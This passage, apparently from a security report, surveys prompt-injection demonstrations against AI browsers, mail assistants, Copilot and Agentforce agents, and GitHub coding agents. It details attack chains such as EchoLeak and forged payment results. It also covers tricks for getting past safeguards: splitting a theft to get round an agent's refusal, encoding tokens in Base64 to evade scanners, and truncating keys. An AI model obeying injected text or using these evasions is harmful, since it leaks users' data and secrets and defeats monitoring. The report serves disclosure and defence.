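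LayerX notified Perplexity on 20 October 2025, OpenAI and the three smaller firms on 30 October, and Anthropic on 26 January 2026. LayerX says OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's patch failed and the other three never replied. Mascellino (2026) wrote in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* on 24 June that Infosecurity Magazine had contacted the vendors separately, but his article includes no response from them.

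### Claude for Chrome and the forged click

In July, Manifold Security reported that another browser extension could start Anthropic's Claude for Chrome on tasks involving the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. The Hacker News (2026) notes that LayerX had disclosed a related flaw, ClaudeBleed, in late April. Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on the claude.ai website, regardless of who had put it there. According to LayerX, an extension with no special permissions could use this flaw to run any prompt, bypass the user's confirmations and act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub.

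Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Manifold's attack worked within that limit. Claude for Chrome started a task when a particular button on the page was clicked, without checking whether a person had clicked it. A malicious extension could create the button and click it with six lines of code.

By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 under the default setting and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on. In both cases, the victim must already have installed a rogue extension that can run scripts on claude.ai. The Hacker News describes Claude being made to read the accounts but does not describe the attacker receiving the data, so a thief would still have needed a way to extract it.

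Manifold classes this attack as indirect prompt injection, but that is a loose use of the term. The nine prompts are Anthropic's, and the attacker forges a click without writing any text for the model to follow. ClaudeBleed is much closer to prompt injection because it let an attacker supply the prompt. LayerX called ClaudeBleed a confused deputy attack, and that description fits this attack too. Training the model to resist malicious text would not stop the forged click, and Manifold got the same result with three different Claude models.

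Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. On 7 July Manifold found the relevant code unchanged after eight releases. The Hacker News unpacked the same version and confirmed that the check was still missing. As of 14 July Anthropic had not released a fix or responded publicly.

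Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, had repeated his expectation that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension "is fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". The two flaws show that Anthropic's first repair left part of the boundary open, as OpenAI's did between ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent. Because they come from one product, they do not prove him right about every such extension.

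### An email that becomes a memory

ZombieAgent needed an uploaded file to write to ChatGPT's memory, but researchers have since planted memories in a personal agent using only email. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes a July paper in which researchers connected a test inbox to the agent and sent it messages from an account they controlled. The messages passed ordinary spam filters. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user. The Next Web does not name the product or report any vendor's reply.

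The account closely matches *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), which includes a prompt that has a model draft such emails. Each email must read as a believable routine update that an assistant would naturally keep, without the usual wording of an injection, and the agent's visible reply must not reveal the injection. A user who read the email might well see only a dull administrative notice.

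Memory makes this worse. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) explains that personal agents such as OpenClaw keep their memory in a file and include its contents in the system prompt of later sessions. A sentence from a stranger's email first reaches the agent labelled as a tool result. Once saved there, it loses that label and becomes part of the agent's standing instructions, and deleting the email would not remove it.

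Some agents process email without being asked. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) models an assistant that runs whenever an email arrives, processes the message and writes a memory, so sending an email would be enough to start the attack.

The "more than half" figure measures how often the agent saved a false memory, not how often harm followed. A false memory about where to send documents has no effect until the user asks the agent to send one, and even then the agent may ignore it. The rate of damage could therefore be much lower, though an attacker gets many chances if the user never looks at the memory file.

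### What a captured OpenClaw agent could reach

IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* describes a test of OpenClaw by Okta, a company that sells login and identity systems. The test began after the attacker had taken over the user's account on Telegram, the messaging service through which the user controlled the agent, so the attacker could type orders as the user. Because no malicious email or web page was involved, the test shows what an attacker can do after gaining control of an agent, but not how an outsider would gain that control.

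The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to a computer, including the iCloud Keychain, where Apple devices store passwords. It could refuse risky requests, so Okta's team first got it to accept that the user understood the risks. They then had it display an access token in a window on the computer's screen, which was not visible through Telegram. Next, they reset the agent, so it no longer had a record of what it had done, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The screenshot that went to Telegram included the token.

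Splitting the theft into two steps got past the agent's safeguards, because a request for a screenshot looks ordinary when the agent has no information about what is on the screen. Jeremy Kirk of Okta told IT Brew that such attacks have to be "long and slow". An attacker who controls the chat account has time for that, but one who can only send an email would have to get the agent through the same steps without being able to adjust the approach along the way, which is probably much harder.

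### One agent, many accounts and no security team

A private individual may connect mail, payments, passwords and building controls to one assistant to make it more useful, whereas a company usually divides them among different systems and staff. In the Gemini tests, a calendar invitation gave access to the camera, the browser and the home's windows. Mail is especially valuable to a thief because many services let anyone who can read a person's inbox reset that person's password. None of these demonstrations moved money, although attackers have put payment instructions for agents on real web pages.

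The attacker may also be someone the victim knows. Nassi and colleagues list a spouse or boss who wants to find out where the user is, an obsessive fan, and a former friend planning a burglary. These people already have the victim's email address. If they have exchanged messages with the victim before, a calendar that accepts invitations only from known senders may accept theirs. They also want things that have little value on a criminal market, such as one person's location on one afternoon, so the cost of a mass attack doesn't reliably predict whether someone would target a particular person.

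An individual has few ways to find out that their agent has been hijacked. To defend against ShadowLeak, Radware advises stripping hidden text from emails before the agent reads them and monitoring whether the agent's actions still match what the user wanted. It addresses the first measure to enterprises, and few people could set up either at home. Personal users therefore depend on the vendor's repairs and on their own attention to approval boxes. Nassi and colleagues note that most users are not security experts and probably leave their calendar on its default settings. They recommend that an assistant tell users what it has just done and offer a button to undo it, which would help if the assistant had opened a window but not if it had leaked an email.

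Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) advised users to remove extensions they did not fully trust, limit the accounts Claude could reach and consider disabling it on machines with sensitive mail until Anthropic shipped a fuller fix. An employer's administrators could make those changes on every work computer in an afternoon, but personal users first had to hear about the flaw, and Anthropic had published no advisory by mid-July.

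## Demonstrations against workplace assistants and business workflows

Companies with administrators were still vulnerable to EchoLeak, a flaw that the start-up Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It searches whatever the employee using it is allowed to open, including shared sites, team chats and colleagues' documents, so the information an injected email can reach depends on who receives it. An email to a payroll clerk might expose the salaries of the whole firm, while one to an intern might expose nothing sensitive.

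### EchoLeak: from one email to company files

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how Aim's researchers made the attack work.

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads as instructions to the recipient and never mentions AI or Copilot, which was enough to get it past the classifier that Microsoft uses to catch injected instructions.
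2. The email sits in the mailbox until Copilot's search picks it up. Aim made the message long and repeated the instructions under headings such as employee onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence. Search systems of this kind usually cut long texts into chunks and match each chunk to a question by meaning, so every heading gave the email another chance.
3. The employee asks Copilot about one of those topics. Copilot retrieves part of the email along with the company's own documents and puts them all in the model's context.
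4. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in the context and writes it into the web address of an image. Copilot normally strips outside links and images from its answers, but the filter missed a variant notation that puts the address on a separate line.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Microsoft let the Copilot page load images only from approved domains. One of them belonged to Teams and ran a service that would fetch any address passed to it, so Teams contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data with the request.
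6. The employee sees an answer with, at worst, a broken image. Because the email told its recipient never to refer to it, "for compliance reasons", Copilot doesn't name it as a source.

An earlier version of the attack needed the employee to click a link, and another needed them to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The Teams route needed neither. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot scanning mail in the background and acting on the message. In Ravia's more detailed account, the attack is still zero-click, but nothing happens until the employee asks a question that retrieves the email.

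The attack could leak anything in the context, including earlier chat messages and whatever Copilot had fetched from mail, OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams. It gave no access to files that the employee could not open or that Copilot had not retrieved for the question. A web address also holds only a limited amount of text, so one such email is better suited to stealing a password or an unannounced profit figure than to copying an archive. Ravia reports that the repeated headings worked for questions on various topics, but not how often Copilot retrieved the email or followed its instructions.

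### EchoLeak's severity, repair and known victims

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical) on the standard 0-to-10 severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5 (high). Both scores appear in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. Both assessments assume that the attacker needs no account and no action by the victim, and both rate the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft, unlike the NVD, also recorded a small loss of integrity and a "changed" scope, meaning that the flaw in one component harms something outside that component's control. Ravia goes further and describes a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, although no step in the attack alters a file.

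Neither score reflects how much a particular company has to lose. The 9.3 is the same for a firm in merger talks as for one with nothing confidential in SharePoint.

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft first attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and took five months altogether, which he considered very slow. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the final fix went live on Microsoft's servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have protected them before the fix. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June.

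A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that Aim's report had let the company deal with the flaw "before our customers were impacted". Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and three days after publication the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation. Microsoft was well placed to look for attacks because it ran both Copilot and the Teams service that would have carried the data, but outsiders have little means of checking its conclusion. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. That is fair in the sense that Copilot is a real product, but the only data theft anyone has reported took place in Aim's tests.

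### Other ways to borrow an employee's access

The weakness was already known from another workplace product. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor disclosed that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract tokens from private channels through Slack AI, the assistant in the chat service Slack. Zhang and Jiang list the case among real-world incidents, although PromptArmor disclosed a vulnerability rather than an attack. Anyone in a Slack workspace can normally post in a public channel. When an assistant searches for an employee, it may return that post alongside messages from the employee's private channels, and the model then reads both as one text. The attacker needs no access to the private channel, because the employee who asks the question has it.

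After Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, attackers could still use images to get data out of its assistants. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes a newer agent that could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages stayed in the user's account, but they could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened one, the request for an image could carry data to the attacker.

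The Cowork attack could also steal whole files, not just text short enough to fit in a web address. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login, so an attacker could download a file if the agent leaked its link. Changing the employee's password might not cancel the link.

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes attackers using specially built links to steal emails and authentication codes. An attacker can use a stolen code to log in to another service, though the code usually works for only a few minutes. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* lists the flaw as fully mitigated, again with no action needed from customers.

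### A public form as the way in

An attacker needed an employee's email address to use EchoLeak. If a company lets an agent process entries from a public web form, an attacker can send it a prompt injection just by submitting the form.

*Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (CSO Online, 2026) describes two prompt injection attacks that Capsule Security published in April 2026. One, which Capsule named ShareLeak, targeted an agent made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. The attacker typed instructions into a SharePoint form. The agent read the entry, treated the instructions as its own and used its connected tools to send customer data to an email address the attacker controlled.

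The other attack, PipeLeak, targeted Agentforce, the agent platform of the business software company Salesforce. Many companies use a Salesforce form to collect "leads", the contact details of people who may want to buy something. Anyone could enter any text in the form without logging in. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), the agent could treat instructions in one entry as a trusted prompt and email the details of other leads to an attacker. CSO Online reports that an attacker could steal these details in bulk.

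An agent needs one person's record, and perhaps a few others, to handle that person's enquiry. The agent in Capsule's test could read far more, and the stranger who filled in the form could exploit all of that access. The people in the stolen records lose some privacy, and the company may lose its list of prospects to a competitor. This can happen even if neither group does anything wrong or uses the agent.

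Both companies patched the flaws. According to Claw Times, Capsule reported to Microsoft on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft released its patch 52 days later, on 15 January 2026. The site's claim that the patch failed remains unverified. MITRE published the official record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 22 January, almost three months before the press coverage.

STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists ShareLeak with a score of 7.5, which is high, alongside Microsoft's own label of critical. That score is based on a high loss of confidentiality, no loss of integrity and unchanged scope, as is the NVD's score for EchoLeak. Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher with the same loss of confidentiality, so the difference comes from its judgement of scope and integrity. PipeLeak had no official score. According to Capsule, Salesforce had not given it an entry in the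 public catalogue or issued an advisory by the time of publication, so a security team that relies on the catalogue would have missed it.

*Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes both cases as realised harm. However, STAR Labs reports that Microsoft assessed ShareLeak as "not exploited", and the other accounts describe tests by researchers.

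Less than a year before PipeLeak, Salesforce had repaired the same kind of form after an attack named ForcedLeak, which had a severity score of 9.4. In that attack, demonstrated in 2025, Noma Security put instructions in an Agentforce lead form and showed how an attacker could extract customer data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that an attacker could have exploited. PipeLeak sent the data by email instead, which restricting web addresses does little to prevent.

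Some agents start work whenever an email arrives. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a 2025 attack on such an agent in Copilot Studio and warns that the consultancy McKinsey had set up a customer service agent to respond to any email. The attacker can choose when to attack such an agent and send a new version as soon as one fails, whereas EchoLeak's attacker had to wait for an employee to ask a suitable question. According to Zenity's account for the Cloud Security Alliance, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months, but Zenity's tests suggested that the fix mainly enabled a filter to recognise Zenity's own payload.

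### When the customer is the attacker

The aim of all these attacks was to copy information, but a customer who talks to a company's agent may have the simpler aim of paying less.

In December 2025, the security company Tenable tested prompt injection on a travel-booking agent it had built in Microsoft Copilot Studio, using a SharePoint list of invented customers. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) reports that a simple prompt injection made the agent reveal card details and book a trip for $0. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* adds that the attack bypassed the agent's identity checks and exposed several customers' records, and attributes this to overly broad permissions. A booking agent may need to edit a reservation when a customer changes a date, but it rarely needs to let the customer change the price.

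Tenable's test showed that an agent on a widely used product could write a false price into a business record because a customer told it to. Tenable chose the agent's instructions and permissions, so the test doesn't measure how many companies have built agents this badly.

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), from Akamai, which sells network security, describes a subtler attack on Varda, a fictional AI travel agent that can search for flights, take payments, issue bookings and send email. The attack is a direct prompt injection by a customer who wants a free flight, and the victim is the company that operates Varda.

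Varda normally finds a flight, takes the payment and then books the seat. The attacker first has to learn how Varda determines whether a customer has paid. By asking what must happen before a booking and noting the exact wording of refusals, the attacker discovers a rule that Varda must not confirm a booking without a successful payment on record. Further questions reveal the names of the tools and what each one requires. The booking tool needs an identifier for the chosen flight offer and a transaction number from the payment tool, neither of which a customer would normally see.

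The attacker then makes up a payment result. Genuine tool results also reach the model as text, so it may accept a good imitation, with a transaction number in the right place, as proof of payment. Varda then skips the payment step and calls the booking tool with the invented number. This follows the rule as the model interprets it. The rule requires a payment "on record", and the model looks for that record in the conversation instead of the payment database, which the customer can't write to.

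If the booking tool checks only that the transaction number is filled in, it issues the ticket. Amit recommends that every tool behind the agent verify its own inputs, for example by confirming that the transaction exists in the database. That check alone is not enough, because a customer who once paid $40 for a real booking could reuse that transaction number for a $900 flight. The tool also has to check that the amount and the customer match, and that no other booking has used the payment.

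Amit calls Varda representative of real systems but doesn't say how many companies have booking tools that skip these checks. Online shops had to verify payments on their own servers long before they had agents, so a company that connects an agent to a well-built booking system may already be safe. The danger is greater when a company builds new tools for the agent and relies on the model to enforce the order of the steps.

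### Why a false approval can be hard to find and undo

After the attack on Varda, the operator's booking system holds a confirmed seat with a transaction number beside it. Help desk staff would see a paid booking. The operator discovers the fraud when it compares bookings with payments and finds a transaction number that matches no payment. If it does this every night, it can probably cancel the ticket before the flight. With a check at the end of the month, the customer may have flown, and the operator may still owe the airline for the seat.

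A payment to the wrong party can pass even that comparison, because the money did leave the account. Zhang and Jiang point out that a transfer of a plausible amount to a plausible payee looks the same as a legitimate one. To catch it, a checker must compare the payee in the transfer with the payee in the user's original request to the agent, but few accounting records contain that request.

Manipulating an assistant does not always leave a false record for an auditor to find. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a chief financial officer who asks a manipulated assistant to compare cloud suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends one called Relecloud. If the officer signs the contract, the approval is genuine, the supplier delivers what it promised and the accounts balance. An auditor would have to question the assistant's advice, which the company may not have kept.

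Undoing a false approval also involves people other than the approver. Suppose an agent at a firm marks a forged $18,000 invoice as approved on Monday. The firm pays it on Tuesday, and by Friday the expense has gone into a budget report and a tax calculation. Before the payment, the firm could have fixed the error by changing one field. By Friday, restoring Monday's backup would also erase a week of genuine orders, so the firm has to reverse each affected entry separately and ask the bank to recover the money. By contrast, a leaked document leaves the firm's records correct. The firm cannot take the information back, but it can read its own copy to see what the attacker learned and whom to warn.

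To repair the damage, an investigator has to find out what the agent did and what was in its context at the time.

| What the investigator must establish | Where the evidence is | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which text the model read, and who wrote it | The saved context, including retrieved emails and form entries | EchoLeak's email told Copilot not to name it as a source |
| Whether each tool result was genuine | The tools' own logs, compared with the conversation | Varda's payment appears in the conversation but not in the payment system |
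| What left the company | Network logs, plus the agent vendor's logs | The request may go to an approved domain or start on the vendor's servers |
| Who approved the action, and what they saw | Approval records and the text on the approver's screen | A genuine approval may rest on manipulated advice |
| Which later steps relied on the false record | Payment, delivery and accounting systems | Each later entry looks correct on its own |

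The vendor holds some of this evidence, as it did in the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser did make a request, but to a Microsoft Teams address, which few security teams would have reason to question.

An investigator also can't rely on asking the agent the same question again, because the model may answer differently, the search may retrieve other documents, or the attacker may have deleted the form entry. Unless the company or its vendor saved the context when the agent acted, the investigator may be able to prove that the approval was false but not find out which text caused it or which other approvals that text affected.

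## Demonstrations against coding agents and software build systems

Open-source software projects invite strangers to write to them, whereas a stranger attacking a company's assistant needs an employee's address or a public form. Many projects keep their code in repositories on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request) or a pull request (a proposed code change). Busy projects receive more of both than their maintainers can read, so some have an agent read them first.

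A coding agent can usually run commands, which most mail assistants cannot. It needs them to test and repair code, but a command can also read any file or contact any server that the agent's account allows. The computer the agent runs on often holds secrets. GitHub Actions, for example, runs automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary computers called runners. According to Microsoft (2026), a runner may hold a GitHub token for acting on the repository, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys to outside services. The build pipeline uses these secrets, but an agent that sorts bug reports on the same runner may be able to read them too.

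*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of GitHub that found about 30,300 workflow files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. Many of the projects with these files may be safe, because a workflow may have access to few secrets or need a maintainer's approval before it runs.

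### From a stranger's text to a software release

An attack that goes all the way has six steps.

1. A stranger puts a payload in an issue or a pull request.
2. GitHub starts a workflow automatically, and the workflow copies the stranger's text into the agent's context.
3. The hijacked agent runs a command or opens a file that reveals a secret.
4. The agent puts the secret where the stranger can read it. On a public repository, a comment is enough.
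5. The stranger uses the secret to change the code or the files that build it.
6. The pipeline publishes the result, and other people install and run it.

Researchers often stop at step 4. How much further a real attacker could go depends on the stolen secret. With a key for an AI service, an attacker can run up the owner's bill but can't access the code. The workflow's GitHub token normally expires when the job ends, so an attacker who finds it in a comment may be too late. A publishing token or a developer's personal access token can work for months.

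An attacker may not need a publishing token. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) began with the workflow that labels issues in OpenAI's Codex repository. They injected instructions into it, escaped the agent's sandbox, read secrets from memory and poisoned GitHub's cache. Later workflows reuse files from this cache, so a job with few permissions can affect a later job that has more. The work shows a route towards a tampered Codex package, but Worty and Madder do not claim that OpenAI shipped one. Isbarov and colleagues cite a case that did lead to a release, the unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline that appeared in February 2026.

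### Three agents that published their own keys

*Comment and Control* (Guan, April 2026) describes how Guan hijacked three widely used agents on GitHub and made them disclose secrets. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University worked with him on all but the first attack. The attacks sent the stolen data out through GitHub itself, so the attacker needed no server to receive it.

| Agent | Where the payload went | Secrets exposed | Where they appeared | Bounty |
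|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Anthropic key, GitHub token | Comment on the pull request, job log | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title and comments of an issue | Gemini key | Public comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| Copilot agent (GitHub, owned by Microsoft) | Invisible comment in an issue | Two GitHub tokens, a Copilot token, a one-time job code | File in a pull request | $500 |

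Claude Code Security Review looks for security flaws in proposed changes. It copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt, placed no limit on the model's tools and let every command inherit the job's secrets. Guan first wrote a title that made Claude run a harmless command and return the output as a "security finding". *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal keys, and that Guan showed it could. An attacker could then change the title to something like "fix typo", close the pull request and delete the bot's comment.

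The researchers attacked Gemini by adding a fake "trusted content" section below the real user content. This section overrode the agent's safety instructions, and Gemini posted its own key.

As further defences, GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the commands that Copilot ran, scanned its commits for anything resembling a token and used a firewall to restrict its network connections. Guan had Copilot list the details of all running processes, two of which still held the secrets. Copilot encoded the list in Base64, which the scanner did not recognise, and committed it to GitHub, a destination that the firewall had to allow. Somebody on the project first had to assign the issue to Copilot, but would have seen only a harmless request, because GitHub does not display HTML comments.

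Guan does not say how many attempts each attack took. GitHub's defaults block some of these attacks. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub does not normally give secrets to workflows that run on pull requests from forks (copies of a repository under other accounts), which strangers usually work from. But a reviewing agent needs a key to call its model, so a project that wants automatic reviews of strangers' code has a reason to choose a trigger that supplies secrets. Guan says such repositories exist but does not estimate how many. The default also does not cover workflows that start when somebody opens an issue, as in the Gemini attack.

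### A critical rating and no advisory

The reported severity of 9.4 out of 10 applies only to the Claude finding. Anthropic raised it from 9.3, paid the $100 and blocked the command Guan used to list processes. Guan replied that an agent could get the same information by reading system files. Anthropic also stated that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In the documentation, it now tells users to run the action only on trusted pull requests and recommends that a maintainer approve workflow runs for all outside contributors.

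Google accepted the Gemini report. GitHub closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had meant to keep these secrets from the agent's commands. In its final reply, GitHub called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

None of the three companies published an advisory or gave the flaw a CVE number, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* also reports. Guan told Lyons he knew that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the danger. None of the companies answered Lyons's questions, so their side of the dispute is known mainly from the replies Guan quotes.

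An advisory normally tells users which version is safe, but there may be no safe version here. If a tool was never meant to read text from strangers, its maker can also blame how a project set it up. That defence is weak for people who installed the tool before Anthropic revised its documentation, and an advisory could have told them to change one setting.

Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Google has deprecated the Gemini CLI instead of fixing a different flaw in how it fetches plugins, so existing installations remain exposed to it.

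Microsoft soon found another way to steal the Anthropic key, through the general-purpose Claude Code Action. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands and stripped secrets from its environment, but had not isolated the tool that reads files. In a laboratory workflow, Microsoft used a payload that presented the theft as a compliance review and got Claude to remove the first seven characters of the key. Neither Claude nor GitHub's scanner treated the shortened key as a secret, and the attacker could then restore the missing characters. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive system files on 5 May.

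### Instructions that arrive as project settings

Many coding agents read standing instructions from a file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a project's owners maintain. A stranger can add such a file to a pull request. The workflow that reviews the request may then download the file with the proposed code, in which case the agent loads it as the owners' instructions before the review begins.

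Isbarov and colleagues tested prompt injection in real GitHub workflows on temporary repositories, running each attack five times. A request for the Gemini key in a pull request's description failed every time against all three Gemini models. The same request in an instruction file succeeded all five times.

Another of their attacks used a pull request to add a security module with a deliberate weakness. The module compared secret values in a way that could help an attacker guess them from how long the comparison took. A CLAUDE.md file contained an instruction for the reviewer to ignore such comparisons, claiming that a separate security team checked them. Claude did not flag the weakness when the file was present, but did when it was absent. If a maintainer trusted that review and merged the change, the flaw would reach users without anyone stealing a token.

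Both file-based attacks succeeded against seven of the nine models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the workflow. With only five runs, though, zero successful attacks is compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 43%.

Attackers can also use the same kind of file against a developer's own computer. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes tests by Forever Security, which started from a file found on a customer's machine. A website can save an AGENTS.md file to the Downloads folder without asking. If the user had worked in that folder before and opened Codex there again, Codex ran the planted command in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the malware. Codex also changed its own settings so that the command would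 run in every later session. A different approach worked on Claude Code about half the time. Claude Code saved a setting that sent its requests, along with the user's login token, to the researchers' server. The researchers could then use the token to take over the account.

### A public issue and private repositories

Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed in May 2025 that an agent could leak private data without running any commands on the user's computer. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. The user worked with the model Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop, which was connected to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server.

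The researchers posted an issue in the public repository that asked for the game's author to be promoted more, using material from the author's other repositories. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

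The MCP server worked as designed. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private repositories because it was acting through the user's account. That made the agent a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* points out that this one server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

Claude was also at fault, since a model that ignored the instructions in the issue would have leaked nothing. But if the user's token had covered only the Pacman repository, a successful injection could not have exposed the private ones. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped this leak whatever the model did and still let the user work on each repository separately. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, though the argument doesn't depend on its product.

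Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, which gave the user one more chance to stop the leak, but users can choose "Always Allow". Invariant Labs states that many do, whereas DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports this only as the researchers' suspicion. Invariant Labs also says the weakness affects any agent using the GitHub MCP server, whatever its model. Any such agent is exposed to hostile issues, but the experiments focused on Claude Desktop and do not show how often other models would follow the instructions in them.

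A similar combination of permissions created a vulnerability in GitHub's own Agentic Workflows in 2026. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an issue in an organisation's public repository could be used to extract data from its private ones. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that the vulnerable agents could read repositories across the whole organisation and posted the data as public comments. This put every team's private code at risk, whereas Invariant Labs' attack could reach only what one user could read. Cross reports no confirmed use of the flaw outside research.

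### What to revoke, rebuild and check

A hijacked coding agent can disclose private code, leak a token or change code that other people will run. A single attack may do all three, but each harm spreads differently and needs a different repair.

| Loss | How it spreads | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Private code read | Through copies, and through passwords or flaws that readers find in the code | Revoke any secrets in the code, fix the exposed flaws, warn people whose data leaked |
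| Token stolen | To everything the token can reach, including other people's repositories | Revoke the token and every secret within its reach, then look for access that the thief added |
| Code changed | To everyone who installs the release or builds on it | Withdraw the release, rebuild it from checked source without the old cache, tell users to check their machines |

If an attacker has only read the code, the owner has nothing to rebuild. Deleting the public pull request stops more people from reading the code there but does not recover copies already made.

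A stolen token is harder to contain, as a campaign in November 2026 showed. The campaign began with stolen GitHub tokens, not prompt injection, but a token leaked by an agent could be used the same way. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the attacker used 4,837 accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. About one in six pull requests went to a repository that the account did not own but could write to, so an attacker could reach a project through a volunteer's token, which the project had never issued. Where the attacker could add a malicious workflow, they collected more secrets and tried them on cloud accounts. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reports about 1,970 confirmed thefts.

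The owner should first disable the vulnerable workflow, because otherwise its new secrets can leak in the same way, and then revoke the old secrets. A stolen key works until the service that issued it revokes it, even if the owner has saved a new key in the repository's settings. Some tokens are easy to miss. Cybernews reports that GitHub had issued some of the tokens in the November campaign to an app from the hosting company Fly.io, which developers had connected to their accounts. A developer who revoked only personal tokens would have left the app's token working.

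An attacker may keep access even after a victim replaces every stolen secret. According to Help Net Security, the November malware changed permissions on Amazon's cloud so that any Amazon cloud account could use a victim's role. On Microsoft's Azure, it added credentials that let workflows in the compromised repository sign in without any of the old tokens. Someone has to find and remove each of these changes in every connected cloud account. Forever Security's attack on Claude Code creates a similar problem on a laptop, because a user who signed in again and reopened the same folder without removing the planted setting would send the new token to the attacker too.

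In the November campaign, the attacker reversed the change and deleted the workflow's records within a minute, often leaving only a gap in its run numbers. Because the logs may not show what happened, Aikido, the security company that tracked the campaign, advises owners to assume that the attacker has every secret and cloud role the workflow could reach. Accounts hit by a separate campaign in October were also much more likely to be hit in November. Aikido thinks different attackers were responsible, so some owners may not have fixed the weakness used in October.

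After an attacker alters code, maintainers have to check what each release does when someone installs it. Automatic publishing put the November attacker's code into released versions of two packages. One was a module for the Go programming language, where the malicious code was in a workflow file that Go never runs during a build. The other, a PHP package, was much more dangerous, and Aikido advises treating any machine that installed or opened it as compromised. Those machines may hold tokens for other projects, whose owners then have to make the same repairs.

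Revoking tokens does not remove a flaw that a misled reviewing agent let through. The project has to find the changes that the agent reviewed under hostile instructions and have somebody else review them. If a maintainer also merged the attacker's instruction file, every change since the merge may need another review.

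## Attacks and attempts recorded outside research

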